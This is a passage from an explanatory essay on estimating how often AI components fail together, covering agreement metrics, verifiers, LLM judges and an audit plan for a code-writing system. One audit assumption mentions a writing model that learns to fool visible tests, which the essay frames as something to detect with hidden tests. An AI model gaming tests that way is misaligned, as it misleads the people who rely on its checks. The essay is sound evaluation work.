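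Someone deciding whether to build a router needs the lower limit. The best single model failed on 16.4% of the problems. If *w* is at least 3.0%, no rule that picks one of the models' answers can improve on that model by more than 16.4 − 3.0 = 13.4 percentage points. A developer who would need a larger gain to cover the cost can drop the idea without training anything. (This treats the best model's accuracy as exact, but Chen notes that its own confidence limit can take its place.)

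A claim about reliability must use the upper limit. The same 17 cases are compatible with the models failing together on 8.1% of problems, so they can't support a claim that the rate is at most 5%. Smaller samples give wider ranges. Chen's programming result, 5 joint failures in 63 problems, is compatible with any rate from 2.6% to 17.6%.

A sample with no joint failures also has an upper limit. As with passing tests, *n* inputs without a joint failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any *w* above about 3/*n*. The table shows how the one-sided 95% limit changes if a few failures do occur:

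| Joint failures observed | Upper limit on *w* with 300 inputs | Inputs needed to show that *w* is below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 63,000 |

Multiplying the components' individual failure rates does not remove the need for such large samples, because it assumes that the components fail independently. If two components each fail on 1% of inputs, independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.01%, but an error correlation of 0.3 would give 0.31%, which is 31 times as high. A sample of 300 inputs is far too small to tell these rates apart, because even at the higher rate it would contain no joint failure 40% of the time.

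All these limits assume that the developer draws the inputs independently from the operational profile. Three hundred rewordings of the same thirty questions provide little more evidence than the thirty alone. The limits also do not account for marking errors, which matter most when joint failures are rare.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Correct answers are often expensive, and many developers use agreement between components as a substitute. But no measure of agreement can detect an error that all the components share. Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is *Y*. Both make the same error *c*, and each also makes an error of its own, *e*₁ or *e*₂. Their outputs are

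Z₁ = Y + c + e₁ and Z₂ = Y + c + e₂

Subtracting one from the other gives

Z₁ − Z₂ = e₁ − e₂

The shared error cancels out, so the difference between the outputs is the same whatever the size of *c*. For yes-or-no answers, a shared error reverses both outputs, so two answers that matched before still match.

No statistic can recover the shared error from the outputs alone, because *Y* and *c* appear in them only as a sum. A true value of 50 with a shared error of 10 gives the same outputs as a true value of 60 with no shared error.

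Disagreement does give some information. When two components answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share *D* of inputs, then

q₁ + q₂ = D + 2w

If *D* is 6%, the two components' average error rate is at least 3%. If they also give the same wrong answer on another 10% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 13%, but *D* is still 6%.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) gives the same cancellation argument and shows its effect in a working system. Four models searched passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies for debt covenants (loan conditions) with a numerical threshold, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. The first rule counted only covenants in the body of the report, so every model missed those that appeared only in an attached loan agreement.

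When Gun also counted the attachments, the share of reports each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from 20–22%. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, because the models mostly changed their answers on the same reports. In the pair whose disagreement changed most, both models newly flagged the same 384 reports, and the number they disagreed on rose by 48.

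The choice of rule also affected a research finding. The share of reports with a covenant threshold rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the body of each report was counted, but by less than 8 when attachments were included. Two standard agreement scores that correct for chance didn't help, because one rose and the other fell.

Some shared rules do affect agreement. A different filter discarded covenants that a model had labelled as belonging to something other than a debt. The models' labels often differed, and removing the filter lowered disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Even so, in 56 reports the filter had discarded a real covenant from all four models' outputs.

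### Checking the cases where everyone agrees

To find out how many shared errors remained, Gun had two stronger models read a sample of 420 reports in full. Where all four original models had found a covenant, they were right in 138 of 140 sampled reports. Where all four had found none, an estimated 5% of the reports contained one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models had therefore missed about one in eight of the reports with a covenant threshold.

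The Dawid–Skene model, a common statistical method, would have given false reassurance. It estimates each component's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, assuming that errors are independent given the correct answer. For a report in which all four models found nothing, its estimated chance of a missed covenant was below 0.01%.

All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the software that selected passages had left out the relevant text. In eight, the prompt did not cover that kind of condition. In two, the system ignored a threshold because the report stated it as a formula. In the last case, all four models found the covenant, but a program that checks quotations discarded their answers because the sentence ran across a page break. Adding a fifth model to the same system would probably not have caught any of these.

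The 5% estimate depends on Gun's broad definition of a covenant. The figure was about 1% for ordinary tests that a borrower must keep meeting. The two readers were language models, so their agreement can't rule out shared errors. But they avoided the original system's rules by reading whole reports, and Gun settled the cases where they disagreed.

On yes-or-no questions, components can all be wrong only when they all agree, so a developer who wants to estimate *w* should label those cases. The developer should also recheck each apparent joint failure, because the answer marked correct may be wrong. In a separate test, twelve other models agreed with each other but not with a stronger reference model on 11 documents. Gun read the documents and found that the reference model was wrong on seven, the twelve models were wrong on two, and two were unclear.

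A verifier's own verdicts can't replace such checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* tested a system in which a small model answered school mathematics problems and a verifier decided which answers to replace with a stronger model's. Judging by the verifier's verdicts, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout the experiment. The actual error rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because further training had made the small model worse and the verifier accepted many of its mistakes. The experiment covered only one training run, but ordinary variation between runs would not explain a gap this large.

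### Contradictions that prove a shared error

We can sometimes prove that two models share an error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The fraction of claim pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on the fraction of false claims that both models accept.

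In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. An observer without labels can count the 6 pairs on which both models contradict themselves and conclude that the models share errors on at least 6% of the false claims, compared with the actual rate of 10%.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. That model was consistent, so its answers look the same as those of a model that got both claims right. No further analysis of the same answers can raise the bound, because swapping which claim is true in those 4 pairs would turn the shared errors into correct agreement without changing any of the models' answers.

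The 6% bound applies to the 100 pairs in the example. If those pairs are a random sample from a larger set, the exact binomial limits for 6 in 100 are 2.2% and 12.6%, so the lower bound for the larger set is 2.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues applied the method to three sets of real questions, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. For a typical pair of models, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, depending on the set. The method could certify only 2% to 11% without labels.

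The bound is least informative for the most consistent models. A model trained to give opposite answers to opposite claims rarely contradicts itself, so the bound will be close to zero however many errors the model shares with another. A positive bound proves that shared errors exist, but a bound of zero doesn't rule them out.

The claims must also be real opposites. "Some members voted yes" and "Some members voted no" can both be true. When they are, two models that accept both claims are right, but the method counts a shared error. This is a risk if a model writes the opposite claims.

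When labels are scarce, a developer can use confidence to choose which agreed claims to check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims by how close the less certain of two probes was to the opposite classification. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all the agreed claims. This ranking helps find errors, but estimating their total number still requires a random sample.

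### Asking a verifier more than once

For a verifier that checks each answer several times, the dangerous kind of shared failure is accepting the same wrong answer every time. As Han's earlier example showed, two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation between checks, which is

(share accepted twice − f²) / (f(1 − f))

The correlation is 0 if every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, and 1 if some always pass and the rest never do.

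Collecting more verdicts per answer makes it possible to estimate results for longer series of checks. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer on 3 of 5 checks. Among those checks, it accepts the answer both times in 3 of the 10 possible pairs, and all three times in 1 of the 10 possible groups of three. Averaging each share over all the wrong answers estimates the fraction that would pass two checks, and the fraction that would pass three.

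Five verdicts per answer are therefore enough to measure series of up to five checks directly. Predicting the effect of a sixth or tenth check requires an assumption about how the chance of passing varies between wrong answers. Han suggests testing that assumption by fitting the model to a few verdicts, predicting the result of a longer series, and then running that series.

Two verdicts per answer give a reasonable estimate of the correlation if there are enough answers. In one of Han's simulations, with 4,000 wrong answers and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts gave an estimate of 0.27, and three or more gave almost exactly 0.30. For a fixed total number of verdicts, more answers are better for estimating the correlation, while more verdicts per answer are better for finding blind spots.

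The sample must consist of wrong answers from the model the system will use. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, the same verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. If the verifier accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was right by about 8 for the small model but by less than 2 for the large one. A developer who tested the verifier on the small model's errors, then deployed it with the large model, would greatly overestimate its value. Testing on errors that people plant by hand can mislead a developer in the same way.

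### How many labels a judge can save

Developers often label a few answers and have a language model judge the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how many labels this can save when they estimate a model's accuracy.

Using only a judge's answers to score models can make a better model look worse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. Compared with the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores only 90, because B differs from the judge on more of the questions that the judge got wrong.

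A small labelled sample can correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge approves 84% of 10,000 answers. Experts mark 200 of these answers and find 75% correct, while the judge approves 85% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is 10 percentage points too high on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate of accuracy across all the answers is 74%.

The precision of this correction depends mainly on the labelled answers, and even unlimited verdicts from the judge cannot change that. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's verdicts make each label worth at most

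1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdict is also correct on 90 of them. The saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Most that each label can be worth |
|---|---|
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 1 label |
| Accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 1.25 labels |
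| Rejects 10 right answers | 1.8 labels |

In the first row, the judge approves every answer, so its verdicts provide no information even though they are correct 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, a label used with the judge can never be worth more than two labels without it. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

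The savings were usually smaller in practice. On a general-knowledge benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, using judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts produced savings below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the savings somewhat.

A judge can save more labels if it is better at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label as useful as up to 4 labels without a judge. A judge is most likely to have this advantage on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. Selecting answers to label more carefully, rather than at random, may also help a little.

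The limit also applies to estimating how often components fail together, because the proof requires only a yes-or-no outcome. If all components fail together on 1% of inputs, a judge must identify joint failures with more than 99% accuracy to cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

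## Auditing a whole mechanism before relying on it

Before relying on a system, a team that has measured shared failure still has to decide how much failure it can accept, look for weaknesses nobody has measured yet, and plan what to do when conditions change. The audit below covers these tasks in order, using the code-writing system from the opening section, in which one model writes a change, a second reviews it, a test suite runs and a person approves the result. The figures for that system are invented.

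### State the claim and the tolerable failure rate

A claim that a system is reliable can be tested only if it names a failure, a set of inputs and a rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 changes a month for a billing program, and the company can tolerate one fault a month that charges customers the wrong amount. The claim is then that at most 0.1% of the model's changes put such a fault into use, given the kinds of changes the team makes now.

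This also gives a target for the checks. If the model makes a serious fault in 2% of its changes, or 20 a month, the three checks together can miss at most one in 20, or 5%. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets similar targets. According to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a safety function at the standard's lowest level may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it has to act, and one at the highest level on 0.001% to 0.01%. The 5% billing target falls within the lowest level.

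### Write assumptions that could prove false

The six assumptions from the opening section become testable once the team writes down what would refute each one.

| Assumption | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The checks miss different faults | All three miss far more faults than their separate miss rates predict |
| The reviewing model adds information | It approves faulty changes about as often as sound ones |
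| The combining rule works | A change goes through although a check rejected it or never ran |
| Someone can recognise a billing error | Approvers accept wrong calculations about as often as right ones |
| The writing model has not learned to fool the tests | Its changes pass the tests it can see but often fail hidden ones |
| The tests resemble actual use | Some common kinds of customer or request never appear in the tests |

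### Trace the shared causes

Carmakers have a formal method for this step, called dependent-failure analysis. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities (Ansys, *ISO 26262 Definitions*). A carmaker can split a strict safety requirement between two elements and hold each to a lower level, but only after making the case that the elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise both must meet the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

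Engineers use checklists to find what a mechanism's elements share. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist for car software, includes libraries, operating systems, configuration data and inputs. For projects that need two different programs, it adds development tools, staff, and social and cultural background. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent failure analysis for safety critical IP and SoCs* points out that when a chip has a second, identical processor core to back up the first, a systematic error can affect both.

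A similar list for the code-writing system would cover:

- **Model lineage.** The writing and reviewing models may share a base model or training data.
- **Prompts.** Both may receive the same company instructions, including any mistake in them.
- **Data sources.** The program and its tests may read the same outdated table of tax rates.
- **Tools.** A search tool that skips some files hides them from both models.
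- **Specification.** Every step may depend on one ambiguous sentence, as with the customers who had "not ordered in 90 days".
- **Infrastructure.** If one supplier runs both models, an outage can remove the writer and the reviewer together.

Developers often can't find out how two models are related, as with Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. It is safer to assume that models of unknown lineage share one until measurements suggest otherwise. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence that a list of causes is complete and a justification for leaving out unusual ones.

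### Why a checklist score is not enough

IEC 61508 uses a checklist to estimate the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The checklist has 37 questions in eight groups, such as physical separation, diversity, training and environmental control. Each favourable answer earns points, and the total determines the estimate. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) argues that the standard doesn't explain where the points come from, which makes it hard to add questions.

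Field data suggest the scores can be too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended common-cause fractions of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%. The IEC method gives at most 10% for sensors and valves, and at most 5% for the logic that connects them.

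This difference matters a great deal for redundant equipment. If two valves each fail 1% of the time, both fail about 0.06% of the time when the common-cause fraction is 5%, and about 0.16% of the time when it is 15%.

The scale stops at 10%, which is far too low for language models. In the beta-factor model, the error correlation is close to the common-cause fraction (0.18 for a fraction of 20% in the earlier example). Models from different families had average error correlations of 0.26 to 0.47 in the studies compared earlier, which would correspond to fractions well above 10%. The scoring method also covers only hardware-related failures, as the title of its annex in IEC 61508 states, and hardware measures such as separate cabinets and cables don't prevent errors caused by shared training data.

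A deeper mismatch with ISO 26262 is that the standard covers hazards from malfunctions and, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), doesn't address a system's nominal performance. A model that misreads an ambiguous request hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, because nothing in it has broken. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argued that existing failure analysis still applies, since faults in machine learning, like most software faults, show up as wrong outputs for some inputs. That is a fair description of their effects, but it doesn't help an engineer find the causes in a training set. Engineers can still look for shared causes of failure in AI systems, but they have to use measurements to estimate how often those causes lead to failures.

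### Plant known errors

A team can plant errors to learn which faults each check catches. To plant coding mistakes, it can restore bugs it once fixed or alter the model's code. To prompt misreadings, it can give the writing model ambiguous requests whose intended meaning is already on record. Every check has to examine every planted fault, even those an earlier check caught, or the team can't count how many faults the checks catch in common.

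Suppose the team plants 80 faults and gets these results:

| Planted fault | Number | Reviewing model caught | Tests caught | Person caught | Nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | 40 | 28 | 34 | 20 | 1 |
| Misread request | 40 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 30 |

The team planted equal numbers of each kind, but past incidents suggest that nine in ten serious faults are coding slips. Weighted by this mix, the reviewing model misses 36% of serious faults, the tests miss 23.5% and the person misses 53%. Multiplying these rates gives 4.5%, which meets the 5% target. The share that all three actually miss is

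90% × 1/40 + 10% × 30/40 = 9.75%

About two serious faults a month would therefore get through, twice the tolerable number. Misreadings cause only a tenth of the faults but three quarters of those that get through. A fourth check that reads the same request might add little. The team could instead ask customers' representatives to confirm ambiguous requests. If this prevented three quarters of the misreadings, about 0.8 serious faults a month would get through, which would meet the target. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 40 faults of each kind.

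The team should then test the complete system with a new set of planted faults, because an approver who sees a favourable review may look less carefully. Reviewers should not know which changes contain the faults. Someone else should have a list of those changes and an automatic block that keeps them out of the released program.

### Test the combining rule and compare costs

The program that combines the verdicts needs its own tests, especially for unusual cases. The team can check how it handles a missing review, a test run that crashes before the first test, and a review that describes a serious defect but ends in approval. If the program treats "no failures reported" as a pass, it will also count a test suite that never ran as passing.

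The team should next compare the full system with the best single check, in this example the test suite, at equal cost. If each AI review costs $20, reviewing 1,000 changes a month costs $20,000. The team should find out how many more planted faults the tests would catch if it spent that money, and the approver's time, on them instead. Comparing the full system with the writing model alone would make almost any added check look worthwhile.

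### Decide when to stop relying on the system

The team should choose its warning signs before it relies on the system, when it has less reason to explain them away. If the true rate is one serious fault a month, four or more will occur in about 2% of months. Four in one month would therefore be a reasonable signal to stop automatic releases and have a second person check every change.

Serious faults may take months to discover, so the team also needs earlier warning signs. It can keep planting a few errors each month and track whether the checks catch fewer of them. A sudden rise in approvals, a new kind of request, or a change of model or prompt should also trigger a review. For each of these signs, the team should write down who can suspend the system and what will replace it.

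### Keep a record of doubts

Safety engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, describes a version that includes a systematic search for reasons the argument could be wrong. They had seen traditional safety cases work poorly for systems based on machine learning.

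The argument consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines a "defeater" as a doubt or objection to any of these parts. In the code-writing system, the claim might be that the tests catch billing errors, with the planted-error results as evidence. One defeater would be that the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. The team might refute this doubt by having someone else write a hidden set of tests and comparing the results. If the doubt is right, the team must change the system or weaken the claim. The team may also accept a small remaining doubt, but must disclose it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts such doubts into seven broad categories, which auditors can use as a starting point.

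Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. They looked at a fragment of the argument with seven parts, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future.

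Multiplying the confidences assumes that the parts are independent. Adding the doubts gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one part is wrong, however the parts are related. With seven parts and a doubt of 0.7% about each, that limit is 4.9%.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the models may share errors. Their recommendation to bring in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws seems more useful.

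### An audit of three models reading hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues, from the universities of Hull and Leeds, carried out several of these steps on a real system. As described earlier, three models read official pages on nine chemical substances, and a vote kept each hazard code that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if its codes exactly matched those on the official record.

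The researchers separated the two substances with a single hazard code from the seven with several. They assumed an operational profile in which 80% of requests concern substances with several codes. The last column shows the failure rates they estimated for that mix.

| | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
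| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

These figures depend heavily on the profile. Qwen failed on 43% of the runs with several codes and on none of the others, so its simple failure rate is 34% when 80% of requests have several codes. With an even mix, it would be 21%.

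Voting protected the system from Qwen's failures but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. Since GPT-5-mini never failed, the vote would be wrong mainly when the other two models failed together and outvoted it. If their failures were independent, this would happen on about 10% × 43% = 4.3% of the harder requests, or 3.5% of all requests. A team that already knew GPT-5-mini was the best model would have had little reason to add the others.

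The prediction was somewhat pessimistic. If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is only weak evidence that their failures are independent or complementary, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If each model's failing substances had been drawn separately at random from the seven harder ones, the chance of no overlap would still have been 4 in 7. The prediction also counted any two failures as a failed vote, but when two models omit different codes, each code still gets two votes.

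As discussed earlier, errors in counting the votes could matter more than a common cause behind the models' failures. But Tunctürk and colleagues assumed the rates of both without measuring them. Testing the models on more substances could show how often they fail together, and logging counting errors could show how often those occur.

The main limitation is that the table's estimates treat ten readings of one page as if they were ten independent tests. Counting each substance once widened the range for GPT-5-mini to 0.4–33.5% and the predicted range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

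The study also used nine hand-picked substances, and the models may have remembered the codes from training instead of reading them. Its operational profile was assumed, not based on records of use. A company couldn't easily base the profile on such records either, because nobody knows how many codes a substance has until someone has read the page. It would have to estimate the number from something known in advance, such as the size of the molecule. The study is therefore better evidence for the method than for the reliability of these models.

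### What an audit cannot show

Two papers from 1993 explain why no practical amount of testing can establish very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs fail independently.

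Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining bugs show up less often and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Reaching that target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a simple rule for a system about which we know nothing except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

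t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, we would need to have seen a billion already. Strong evidence from other sources could improve the odds, but it is hard to get. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the corresponding estimate of its chance of success on the next is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it still falls far short of the evidence needed for a billion hours.

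The billing target of 0.1% is modest enough to test. By the rule for samples without failures, the team needs about 3,000 changes in a row without a serious fault to support the claim that it meets the target with 95% confidence, which takes three months of work. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the team will never collect enough evidence about any one version.

Evidence about the old version may still be relevant to the new one, but nobody has a reliable way to say how much. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and that even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Teams may also not notice that the version has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues used general names for GPT-5-mini and Gemini instead of dated versions, so the same names could later refer to different models.

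They suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, prompt or mix of uses changes, and holding back the new version until it passes. For the code-writing system, the team could rerun the 80 planted faults in a day or so. The rerun would reveal a large drop in how many faults the checks catch, but it couldn't re-establish a rate as low as 0.1%.

New inputs can make an audit out of date even if every component stays the same. Suppose the company expands into another country, where unfamiliar billing rules raise misread requests from 10% to 20% of serious faults. The checks still catch each kind of fault at the same rate, but the share of serious faults that all three miss rises from 9.75% to 17%.
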